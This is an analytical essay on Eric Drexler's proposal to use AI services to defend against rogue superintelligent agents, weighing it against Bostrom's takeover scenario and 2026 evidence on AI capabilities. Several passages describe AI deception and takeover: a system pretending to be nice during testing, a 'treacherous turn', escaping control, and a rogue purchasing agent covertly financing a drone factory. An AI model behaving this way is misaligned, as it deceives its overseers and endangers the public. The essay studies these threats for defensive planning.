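# Using superintelligent-level AI services to defend against rogue agents and stabilize the world

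## AI services, AI agents and the fear of takeover

The defensive use of AI services is a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its main source is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In it, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that people could build AI systems that do particular jobs far better than any human before anyone built a machine with broad goals of its own, and that they could use those systems to prepare for such a machine. Much of the report responds to his colleague Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute.

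### The takeover scenario

The idea of an "intelligence explosion", which Bostrom made famous, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that the machine could design a better machine, and an intelligence explosion would follow. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) quotes the passage and adds that AI is likely to pass through the human level quickly.

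*Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014), written for an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. Second, the program comes to contribute more to its own improvement than its makers do, and its abilities grow rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret by forming a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping human control if the plan requires it. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset so that nobody can oppose it. Useful abilities for a takeover include strategy, hacking, social manipulation, technology research and making money. Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" only when they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization.

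The secret phase makes the scenario hard to guard against by testing. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a public that has concluded from driverless cars and military robots that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers test the new system in a sealed environment, and it behaves well. It would behave well whether or not it was safe, because a weak system with harmful goals has good reason to cooperate until it is strong. Bostrom calls the moment it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". If by then the system has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, any attempt to stop it will fail.

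Readers disagreed about how large a lead a takeover would require when Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, put the topic to the same reading group. One of them, Joshua Fox, offered the example of the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which Cortés and Pizarro each took an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and local rebels had contributed much to the Spanish victories. Daniel Kokotajlo reasonably answered that an AI could find local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued from economics that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output.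 Christiano allowed that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared, but he said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

Other critics attacked different parts of the scenario. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares the book's title, complained that arguments that a catastrophe is merely possible often pass for arguments that it is likely. The logical point is fair, but a catastrophe on that scale would be worth preparing for even at modest odds.

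Drexler's objection, which comes closest to Christiano's, concerns the world in which the superintelligent machine appears. Oxford University Press, Bostrom's publisher, sums up the fear by saying that human fate would come to depend on the machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The comparison works because gorillas have nothing on their side that can plan as well as a human. Drexler observes that the classic scenarios put humans in the same position, because the powerful agent arrives in a world with no other AI of comparable strength, or at least none that people can safely use. He thinks this assumption is probably wrong, and his reasons begin with a distinction between two kinds of AI system.

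### A translator and a profit maximizer

The online forum LessWrong defines Drexler's term "AI service" as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is language translation. A translation service takes a text in one language, returns it in another, and stops.

An AI service can be complex and know a great deal. In his 2018 London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler pointed out that a translator handles a chemistry book better if it knows chemistry, and almost any book better if it knows history and human motives. Ideally it would know everything, but mathematically it would still be a function that takes one string of characters and returns another. Drexler did not consider that an agent.

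An agent told to maximize a company's profit indefinitely, by contrast, can never finish its job. More capital, computing power and influence over legislators would all help it, and so would staying switched on, since it earns nothing after someone shuts it down. Bostrom calls such aims convergent instrumental goals because they are useful steps toward a wide range of final goals. Drexler accepts this reasoning for agents whose goals have no limit in scope or time, but he denies that high intelligence alone makes it apply. For the translation service, acquiring a second data center or guarding against shutdown would be wasted effort, and developers who select for quality at low cost would select against it. He writes that the well-optimized components of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument depends on how well developers optimize.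 If they do not press hard for economy, or if they measure the wrong thing, they could end up with a system that has abilities its task never requires.

The profit maximizer is an example of a unified agent, a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals across many domains over a long time. It would write the advertisements, bargain with suppliers and move the money. That alone does not make it a rogue agent, which is an AI agent that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they can no longer control. A profit maximizer that cheats customers on its owner's orders is harmful but not rogue. If it cheats them against orders and the owner can still switch it off, it has misbehaved but remains under control. It becomes rogue if the owner tries to switch it off and cannot.

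A system is superintelligent-level, or SI-level, at a task if it performs the task far better than the best humans, whether or not it is an agent. Good's definition required one machine to have all intellectual abilities, and later definitions followed it. Drexler thinks these definitions also conflate two meanings of "intelligent". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Humans combine the two abilities, but software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning anything further. An SI-level translator may therefore be unable to improve itself, and a profit maximizer that keeps learning may still be bad at business.

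The translator and the profit maximizer are easy to tell apart because they stand at opposite ends of a range. A self-driving car perceives, plans and acts, so Drexler calls it an agent, but it is also a service because its job ends when the passenger arrives. The profit maximizer's job has no such bound. Bounds come in degrees, however. An agent told to raise sales by five percent before the end of the quarter, on a fixed budget, has a deadline but could still scheme for three months. Drexler concedes that no sharp line divides agents from non-agents, and that services which depend on one another might together begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. This is a serious concession, because anyone who hopes to rely on services needs to know when they have stopped being services. Drexler wanted researchers to study the conditions under which this happens.

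### General intelligence without a general agent

A translator on its own is no match for the machine in Bostrom's scenario, which can do everything. Drexler's reply is a model that he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general intelligence consists of many services, including the service of developing new ones. The model starts from the research and development that produces AI. Drexler's argument about it is short:

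1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, step by step.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still carry out are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research and development, step by step.

The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler takes as a hypothesis. That is fair in this debate, since anyone who fears superintelligence already accepts something similar. The conclusion implies an unfamiliar form of Good's feedback loop. Better tools speed up the research that leads to better tools, but the work is spread across many separate systems that choose network designs, write code, run tests and so on, so no single machine has to rewrite itself or want anything.

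Suppose a client asks for a translation service in a language that no existing system handles. Some development services would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others would propose designs, then build and test the most promising. After release, monitoring services would collect users' complaints, and the development services would release an improved version. The translator itself would contain none of these services. If the development services could meet any other request in the same way, such as one for a spacecraft designer or a theorem prover, the whole collection would be as general as the artificial general intelligence (AGI) of the classic scenarios. In Drexler's term "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS), "comprehensive" therefore corresponds to "general" in AGI.

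In Drexler's account, agents are among the products that AI services can supply. A client who needs one can order one, preferably for a bounded task. But Drexler sees no good reason to build a single unified agent. Services could do the same useful work, and the agent's builders would also have to fit an entire research industry inside one opaque system. He argues that commercial and military rivals want results, and that a machine's open-ended ambitions are not among the results they want.

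This is open to doubt. The owner of a company might prefer the profit maximizer precisely because it saves the trouble of deciding which services to order. Drexler himself considers it possible, or even likely, that people will build money-maximizers, and says that they present "particularly difficult problems". He is also cautious about the order of events, writing that SI-level services "will (or readily could)" precede SI-level agents. "Will" is a forecast that later AI systems can confirm or refute, while "readily could" is closer to a recommendation. He says openly that the model is meant both to describe AI development and to guide it.

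### The report and its time

Drexler recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research and the chairman of his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, and Drexler described what followed as "decades of procrastination". He eventually wrote them up as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to arguments among AI safety researchers. The institute combined these into a single report in January 2019, according to Oxford's record of *Reframing superintelligence*. Because the report began as separate documents, its sections overlap, and Drexler apologizes in the preface for terms that shift between them.

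In 2018, AI looked much like a collection of services. People used it to translate, search the internet, and recognize speech and images. The most impressive systems were superhuman in one narrow domain, as DeepMind's AlphaZero was at Go. Drexler based his argument about research on a less famous result. Engineers had until recently designed neural networks by hand, but AI systems had begun to design some of them better than the engineers could. Humans still had to define the range of designs that the system searched, as his report acknowledges. General-purpose chatbots were years away, and no AI was capable of running a company for profit. The evidence therefore favored the services model, but there were no capable general agents to compare these services with.

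Drexler never claimed that services would keep dangerous agents out of the world. A collection of services that can develop any AI system can develop a profit maximizer, or something worse, and he says that CAIS would lower the barriers to doing so. So many people want to build AGI that he expects someone to succeed unless others actively prevent it. He doesn't regard the services themselves as harmless either. An excellent translation service can also translate ransom notes, and in the London talk Drexler worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do on its own. One case that troubled him involved both risks. Someone releases a competent hacking system on the world's computers, and the damage may or may not be what that person intended.

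The agent in Drexler's account may be as clever as the one in Bostrom's, and AI services may make it easier to build. But whereas Bostrom's agent faces people with only their own wits and much weaker software, Drexler's faces people who have had SI-level help with research, planning and security for some time, if they have chosen to use it. How could they use that help against Drexler's agent?

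## The proposal and its premises

Drexler's answer takes up only a few pages of the 2019 report. It consists of an argument that the world could be ready for a superintelligent agent before one appears, and a list of measures that would make it ready. The argument has four claims:

1. SI-level capabilities can exist before SI-level agents do.
2. People could use those capabilities to strengthen defensive stability, a condition in which defenses are strong enough, and visibly defensive enough, that no one gains by attacking.
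3. Preparation that nobody opposes can make the defenses very strong.
4. Strong defenses can constrain dangerous agents.

If all four are right, humans could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share their values.

The claim about timing comes from the services model, in which any technology that could produce an SI-level agent could also produce SI-level services. Drexler thinks the services are easier to produce. He then considers today's defenses, which include watchful residents and police in neighborhoods, and military intelligence, arms control and defensive weapons among states. Much of this equipment can also be used to attack, and nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can. This creates a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and they arm in response. Drexler hopes that SI-level services could provide security that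 is "impartial" and "genuinely defensive". An interceptor that can bring down a missile but cannot reach a foreign city comes close to being genuinely defensive, although its owner could still use it as a shield while attacking with other weapons.

The defenses would become strong because of the resources behind them. Drexler argues that a whole civilization would seek resources to protect itself, even though a translation service would have no use for a second data center. With SI-level services, those resources could be "literally astronomical", and builders could give their security systems as large an advantage over a later agent as they chose. In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he explains that this does not require technologies that inherently favor defense. Discussions of such technologies assume that attackers and defenders deploy on roughly the same scale, but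 he expects defenders to be able to deploy on a vastly larger one.

Drexler also has a moral reason for preferring coexistence to a ban on such agents. Some future AI systems, such as detailed emulations of human brains, might be persons, and treating them as equipment could do them grave harm. Other writers have suggested that security would require stunting such beings, enslaving them or preventing them from existing. Drexler replies that if security services were strong enough, humans and artificial persons could live under the same law, with a good deal of freedom for both.

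### Superpowers and supercapabilities

Bostrom defines "superpowers" relative to the rest of civilization, so Drexler introduces the term "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, even if others have it too.

An agent has a supercapability in hacking if it is extremely good at hacking. It has a superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than everyone else combined. Any number of agents can have the supercapability, but no two can have the superpower at the same time, because each would have to be better than the other.

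Suppose that the agent scores 100 and an unprepared world scores 1, so the agent has a hundred times the ability of everyone who might stop it. In a world whose security services score 1,000, the same agent has a tenth of their ability. It has lost its superpower even though it is just as intelligent, which is what Drexler means when he writes that in a prepared world "mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers".

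Bostrom need not disagree, because he limits his conclusion about what a superintelligence would do to a world where the machine has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Drexler's proposal is an attempt to supply both the peers and the safety measures. Bostrom and Drexler differ on how likely the world is to have them in time.

However, the definition alone doesn't make anyone safe. An agent without a superpower might still do terrible damage if attacking is much easier than defending, just as an arsonist can burn down a house despite having far less power than the fire department. The score of 1,000 also assumes that the defenders' abilities add up, which they would not if the services belonged to rivals who obstructed one another. Finally, services don't prevent humans from gaining superpowers, and a government that owned only services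 could do so. Drexler acknowledges that automated AI research could put the leader of an AI race far ahead of the runner-up, and that the leader might then be able to decide the world's future.

### Four measures against a secret factory

Imagine a company's purchasing agent has escaped its owner's control. It rents computers under false names, earns money from online work and sets up a factory through a chain of shell companies. The workers believe they are making crop sprayers, but they are making drones that the agent will arm and use to seize a city. The agent pays its bills and obeys the local building code, so its behavior gives no one a reason to suspect it. This is covert preparation, the third step in the summary of Bostrom's scenario in *Superintelligence 8*.

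Drexler's defense against such an agent would begin years earlier with a design contest. AI services on a "red team" would invent attacks, including secret drone factories, and services on a "blue team" would design security systems to stop them. The teams would fight in a simulation whose physics favored the attackers. Their factory might never break down, for example, and their drones might fly farther than real batteries allow. The defenders would have to accept realistic physics, but they could have as many sensors and interceptors as they needed. If the defenders still won comfortably, a mistake in the simulation would probably not matter much, because the simulation already erred in the attackers' favor. Giving the defenders this much equipment is fair as long as someone actually buys it afterwards.

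The contest would have to be thorough enough for the red team to think of nearly every weapon the agent might build. Drexler says this calls for a good approximation, at least on paper, to what Bostrom terms "technological completion", the point at which a civilization has developed all the technologies it could. The red team's results would also be a collection of excellent plans for attacking the world, which the defenders would have to keep from leaking.

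The defenders would then build the winning systems before an enemy appeared. Sensors and interceptors would already be in place around the city when the agent leased its factory. If the defenders waited until they found the factory, they would have to build interceptors faster than the agent could build drones, and might lose. Drexler describes early deployment as a strong form of "differential technology development", Bostrom's term for developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

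In Drexler's plan, surveillance would continue after deployment but concentrate on physical things, to establish a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do. Suppose each drone needs four battery packs of a special type, manufacturers sold a million packs this year, and inspectors can account for 999,000 of them. The missing thousand could power at most 250 drones. The inspectors can know this without knowing where the drone factory is, who runs it or what the agent wants. Counting batteries has an advantage over testing the agent's behavior, because a treacherous agent would behave well in a test but could not power its drones without the batteries.

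Drexler adds that the limit must not be too cautious. If the inspectors treated all million packs as possible weapons, they would have to prepare for 250,000 drones and treat every bicycle shop as a possible source of weapons. The limit could also be too low if the agent made its own batteries, falsified the sales records or chose a weapon with no scarce parts. Drexler proposes that the inspectors decide what to count by reasoning cautiously from the worst attacks in the design contest, so a good red team should already have tried these tricks. His later essays propose protecting privacy and secrets through "structured transparency", which shares agreed information with agreed parties for agreed purposes and keeps the rest secret.

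The last measure is to act on what surveillance finds, with ample force in reserve. The city might keep 2,500 interceptors ready against at most 250 drones. Better still, it could stop the agent before any drone flew. Drexler distinguishes crude security measures from well-designed ones. A crude policy might ration everyone's batteries or close all private factories. A well-designed policy could be milder, such as delaying a suspicious order until the buyer admits an inspector, but it requires better information, which is one reason to want SI-level services rather than just a large police force.

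Interceptors would have to react before people could meet and decide what to do, but Drexler thinks humans could still set the strategy. He points out that the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, yet that strategy provides for immediate counterstrikes. Humans could likewise decide in advance when interceptors may fire and leave the firing to the AI services.

None of these measures requires aligning the rogue agent, that is, making its goals match what people want. The agent can still want the city, but it can't get enough drones past the interceptors. Drexler sees this as an advantage over the familiar hope that an agent with human values will take control of the world on everyone's behalf.

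### The argument with its missing premises

The four claims do not by themselves imply that the factory will fail. They concern what defenders could do, and they leave out much of what would have to happen for the defenders to do it. Here is the argument again, with the missing premises added as the last four before the conclusion:

1. SI-level services arrive before any agent that could overpower an unprepared world, and this head start is long enough to prepare in.
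2. During the head start, the services can design and build defenses against whatever such an agent could do.
3. No comparable power opposes this work, so the defenders gain a very large advantage in resources.
4. Defenses with that advantage can keep any later agent from taking over the world, whatever its goals.
5. The services are reliable. They do the defensive work that people ask of them, and they do not fail together or conspire.
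6. Some institution pays for the defenses and governs them for as long as the danger lasts.
7. Enough states and companies take part that no agent can grow strong beyond the reach of the defenses.
8. Nobody uses the head start to attack others or seize power.
9. Therefore, the world gets through the head start without a conquest, and no agent that appears later can take it over.

The factory example shows why the additions are necessary. If the service that counts batteries is wrong about the missing packs, there may be too few interceptors. If the city's government sells the interceptors after ten quiet years, the agent can wait until they are gone. If one country lets factories buy batteries without keeping records, the agent will move there. If the general who commands the interceptors uses them to protect a coup, the city falls to a human before the agent can attack.

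The word "unopposed" makes it easy to overlook the danger from human attackers. No superintelligent agent opposes the preparation, since none exists yet, but rival states and companies might have SI-level services of their own during the head start. Some of them might see another country's vast new defenses as a threat. The preparation is therefore unopposed only if these rivals hold back.

The argument is valid with all eight premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of them. If the premises are true, strong defenses are working, funded and sufficiently widespread when the agent arrives, defenses of that kind can stop it, and nobody has conquered the world in the meantime.

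The validity of Drexler's own version is harder to judge, because his claims are about what "can" or "could" happen, and things that are each possible may not be possible together. For example, a head start might be possible only if AI progress is slow, and overwhelming defenses only if it is fast. Drexler needs at least one course of events in which everything on the list comes true. If there is one, he can conclude that superintelligent agents "need not threaten world stability", in the words of his section title.

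That is a much weaker conclusion than a forecast that they will not. If each of the eight premises independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true would be about 43 percent. The premises are surely not independent, since a world that can govern its defenses well is also more likely to persuade others to take part. Still, a plan with many necessary parts can fail even if each part looks promising.

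Drexler would probably consider this calculation irrelevant. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay that restates his views, he calls his method "conditional analysis". He assumes that the effort succeeds and works backward to what that would have required. Another of his essays, *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, contrasts spectators, who debate the odds of disaster, with participants, who look for the preconditions of a good outcome. Looking for preconditions is a sensible way to make a plan, but participants also need some idea of how likely those preconditions are in order to choose between plans.

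### What Drexler leaves open

Before listing his measures, Drexler explicitly sets aside "thorny" political questions about what people will perceive, prefer and do. Afterwards, he describes the result as an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination". He leaves open what policies the security services would enforce and by what physical means, how firmly constitutions should be entrenched, and how many different systems of law could exist side by side. He also leaves open how to reach such a world. Powerful actors would have to see their interests as sufficiently aligned to act, and Drexler's main hope is that they are averse to risk.

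These questions cover most of the missing premises about payment, government and participation. His later paper *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* fills in some of the detail. In it, rival powers deploy defenses jointly, with verification. In 2019 he had mainly asked whether a defensible world was conceivable, so he evidently came to treat cooperation as part of the proposal.

Drexler is more specific about the dangers of the services themselves. He writes that they could make it easier to build dangerous agents and commit crimes, and could disrupt society even if no one intends harm. A service that one person or country uses may threaten the jobs, businesses, privacy or military security of others. He hopes that services will also help to detect and stop people who do intend harm, but he does not claim that this will balance the dangers.

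Drexler also worries about services that please people while harming them. His examples from 2019 are addictive games and online feeds that show people what they already believe. The same problem could affect the advice that a defense depends on. Drexler argues that developers can build advisers that compare options without promoting any one of them, but he concedes that competition may favor advisers with more appealing messages. A minister who wants to hear that the interceptors are sufficient might keep renewing the contract of a service whose assessments support that view. The service would not be a rogue agent, and it might be working exactly as its developers trained it to.

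Drexler also expects the familiar risks of AI, including failures, abuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than most people think, and perhaps in more acute forms. Governments would then have to prepare for a superintelligent agent while still struggling with the effects of the AI services meant to help them prepare.

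## Would strong services arrive well before autonomous agents?

The city in the factory example needs a head start in which to install its sensors and interceptors before the arrival of an agent able to overpower an unprepared world. People who discuss Drexler's proposal often run together three claims about this head start:

1. SI-level services could come before such an agent, if people chose to build them first.
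2. SI-level services will come before such an agent.
3. The head start will be long enough to build defenses in.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it. If the agent appeared a week after the services, the second claim's forecast would be correct, but the city would still fall. Drexler writes that services "will (or readily could)" precede agents, which covers the option and the forecast but not the length of the head start, on which the city depends.

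The head start begins when AI services are good enough to design defenses against rogue agents that do not exist yet, which takes more than a good chatbot. It ends when there is an agent that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. An agent that can book flights or do a week of programming does not end the head start unless it can also do that. The head start is the whole world's lead over such an agent, not one country's or company's lead over its rivals.

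### The argument from research automation

Drexler's case for the order of events builds on his account of automated AI research. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who wants to reach an SI-level agent by rapid improvement first needs very strong AI-development capabilities.
2. Those capabilities consist of research tasks that separate services can perform.
3. Developers can use the same capabilities to build SI-level services for other jobs, including defense.
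4. Therefore, by the time anyone can build an SI-level agent, people can already build SI-level services.

This is a good argument for the option, but it shows only that the services need not come later than the agent. Both could become possible at the same time. For the services to come first, building the agent must take extra work. Drexler says it would, because its builders would have to add tight integration and autonomy to capabilities that work well without them. He doesn't estimate how much extra work this is, and the services' lead could be short because builders with superb AI-development services could hand the work to those services.

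### General learners

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, accepts part of the forecast in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that AI services will probably replace humans at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system that can do nearly all of them. Deep learning might succeed wherever there is plenty of data without ever learning to reason in general. For example, a program trained on court documents could imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do.

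This is less than Drexler needs. A service that replaces an average lawyer is not SI-level, and Ngo thought the most likely candidate for the first strongly superhuman general system was an agent with open-ended goals. Developers might produce one by training a general learner directly, perhaps by letting it act freely in simulated worlds. Ngo also doubted that hard tasks split neatly into services. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how an idea-understanding service would share that impression with an essay-writing service. Even on the simpler tasks of 2019, systems that learned a whole task were outperforming systems that people had assembled from parts. And if many services need the same mental faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once, in one system.

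Drexler's 2019 report has replies to most of this. He argued that broad training need not produce broad goals, since a system can learn skills in an open-ended environment and then apply them to bounded jobs. He thought that learning whole tasks from start to finish worked within a limited scope, and that developers would get breadth by combining many focused competencies.

Ngo has turned out to be closer to the truth on the last point. Today's language models are general learners, and one model can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a blood test. Drexler has since conceded that such models make general agents easier to build than he had thought. His other reply has held up better, since a general model asked for a translation still returns the translation and stops. But the timing argument is weaker, because a company no longer has to finish its services before it starts on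 an agent. It can train one model and sell it as both, and the two products differ largely in the tools, instructions and permissions the company adds afterwards.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, also expected services to come first but not to stay ahead, and Ngo broadly agreed with his points on the report. Systems assembled from parts arrive sooner because they work with less computing power and data. Shah expected a single well-integrated system to overtake them once it had enough of both, first on easy tasks and later on harder ones. If he is right, services will have a head start, and its length depends on how fast computing power grows.

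Drexler also considered something close to the worst case, in which the only route to powerful AI runs through opaque systems that nobody trusts. He proposed that developers keep copies of the earlier, harmless versions and repeat the development from there, making the systems compete to produce the most compact program that could still learn any of a wide range of tasks. A compact learner has no room for geography, history or chemistry that it could look up later, so competition would strip out most of the knowledge a dangerous plan requires. The developers could then train this learner for any services they wanted. The scheme is ingenious, but it supports only the claim that strong services could come first. Developers close to building a very powerful agent would have to go back and redo the work, while their competitors might not.

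### Buyers who want agents

Ngo argues that people might prefer an agent because it is more efficient. For example, a chief executive might get strategic advice from one AI system and have another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either system's work, she only slows them down, and the shareholders may replace her with a system that has a goal such as maximizing the value of their shares. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

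Drexler nevertheless thought the pressure to hand over strategy was weak. People will leave split-second decisions to AI systems, as the city does with its interceptors. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and longer deadlines, and people can compare several pieces of advice before they choose. The executive could therefore keep her job and choose among excellent plans at a human pace. This seems right for a war cabinet, but less so for a medium-sized retailer whose owner would rather spend the time on something else. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his essays, lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions he leaves underexplored.

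Buyers now want products that their makers call agents. Some OpenAI researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Drexler argues that the word "agent" is misleading. He writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "agentic" workflows organize "task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". He adds that developers increasingly combine several components into one system, much as he expected.

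OpenAI's plans fit this description fairly well. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model, so the system is a service by Drexler's definition. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. One reason it gives is that such systems could help defend against dangerous AI agents.

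However, this reply describes what agents are doing in 2026 and gives little evidence about how long they will go on doing only that. "Do this experiment by Friday" and "make our next model better" are both tasks, and a company can move from one to the other in small steps, each of which saves someone work. Drexler can correctly call every product along the way task-focused until quite near the end.

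### An agent made of services

Even if no company wants to sell an open-ended agent, a hobbyist might make one. She could connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans, then write a short program that requests a new plan whenever the old one is finished. If she gave this loop an open-ended goal, the whole system would have that goal even though none of its parts does.

Drexler accepts that comprehensive services could supply such agents, "absent imposed constraints". He again replies that the agent would have strong peers, since the AI services around it would together be more capable than it was.

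That is a fair reply to Bostrom, but it doesn't show that defenders would have a head start. The services around the agent may be doing unrelated work, such as translating novels. They protect the city only if people have already used them to design interceptors and have installed the interceptors. If the hobbyist can assemble her agent within a week of the services becoming available, the defenders have at most that week to do both.

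The head start therefore depends heavily on the "constraints" in Drexler's phrase. In Ngo's summary of Drexler's model, services would make it much easier to prevent people from building unbounded agents, through better coordination and surveillance, if there were the political will. Ngo himself would not rely on worldwide coordination, because it is hard and humans are generally bad at it. Either way, the length of the head start depends partly on policy. This supports the option but weakens the forecast, since AI development does not by itself provide a head start that people have to enforce.

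### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how quickly agents are improving. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans took. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

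By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of METR's test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements of public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the longest tasks that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish would take a human about a work week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. If this continued for a year, the length would grow tenfold, to about ten weeks of human work.

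The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another. At the current pace, that error amounts to little more than four months of progress, which could be ignored when planning for a head start of several years but not for one of a single year.

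These numbers are limited evidence about whether strong services would arrive before autonomous agents. The tasks in METR's earlier set are self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, and most of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In Drexler's terms they are bounded tasks, so an excellent service could score very well without having any goals of its own. But a rogue agent would need the same ability to stay on track through long tasks, for example to run a secret factory.

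It would also need judgment, and models are weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and a choice of research direction is hard to check.

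AI is becoming excellent at well-defined jobs before it can run a campaign of conquest, but this may help Drexler's case less than it first appears to, because designing defenses also takes judgment. The red team in his design contest has to imagine attacks that nobody has specified, which is much like designing a new evaluation. Poor judgment may therefore delay the defensive services as well as the dangerous agent, in which case the services do not yet have a head start.

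Research automation is just as uneven. In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on where its coding agents speed up research and where they remain unreliable. Without human help, the agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, Udinmwen reports. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs trained models. This looks like the piecemeal automation in Drexler's argument, in which AI systems take over some research tasks long before others. A heavily redacted METR study of Anthropic, which Newsroom America also describes, suggests that AI may already have doubled the overall pace of AI progress there.

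METR publishes time horizons only for models that have been released to the public, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. But a company can use a model for research before releasing it. If a company uses its models internally for six months before release, then at the current doubling time, its best internal agent could handle tasks about three times as long as the public record shows. The company might use those months to prepare defenses, which would help. But a city that relied on public services and public measurements would be planning with information that was six months out of date, and the dangerous agent could appear inside the company before the city knew that the head start was ending.

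The record so far favors the claim that strong services "readily could" arrive well before autonomous agents. People have built very useful AI systems that do bounded work under human direction, so developing services first is plainly possible. The forecast that services will arrive well before agents may also come true. But the same models now supply both, so a long gap is unlikely to arise naturally, and none of the measurements shows that there will be time to build anything large.

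### Design time and deployment time

To estimate how much time would be enough, suppose that without help from AI, the city's defenses would take 12 months to design and 24 months to deploy, or 36 months in all. Deployment includes making the interceptors, getting permission to put them on roofs, and training the people who look after them.

Now suppose AI makes design ten times faster and deployment twice as fast. Design then takes 1.2 months and deployment takes 12, for a total of 13.2 months. Making design a hundred times faster would reduce the total only to 12.1 months. Even a perfect design produced instantly would take a year to deploy. The services therefore need a head start longer than the deployment time, however good they become at design.

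Faster research might even make matters worse, because it can also bring a dangerous agent sooner. Suppose that when the services arrive, such an agent would take unaided humans another 120 months of research to develop, and that AI speeds up this research as much as it speeds up the design of defenses. Deployment remains twice as fast throughout.

| Speedup of research and design | Defenses ready after | Agent possible after |
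|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 120 months |
| 10 times | 13.2 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 12.1 months | 1.2 months |

In this example, the defenders finish first only if the speedup is less than ninefold. Beyond that, speeding up AI research further helps the agent's builders more than the city. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them, because research can in principle become very fast, while a defense made of physical objects still takes time to build.

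Strong services could still arrive well before autonomous agents. AI research might not speed up nearly as much as its individual tasks do, since it also has to wait for experiments and computing power. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for code and experiments. People could also decline to do the agent research, or forbid it. OpenAI writes that its reasons for automating research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement, so it evidently thinks people can choose the pace.

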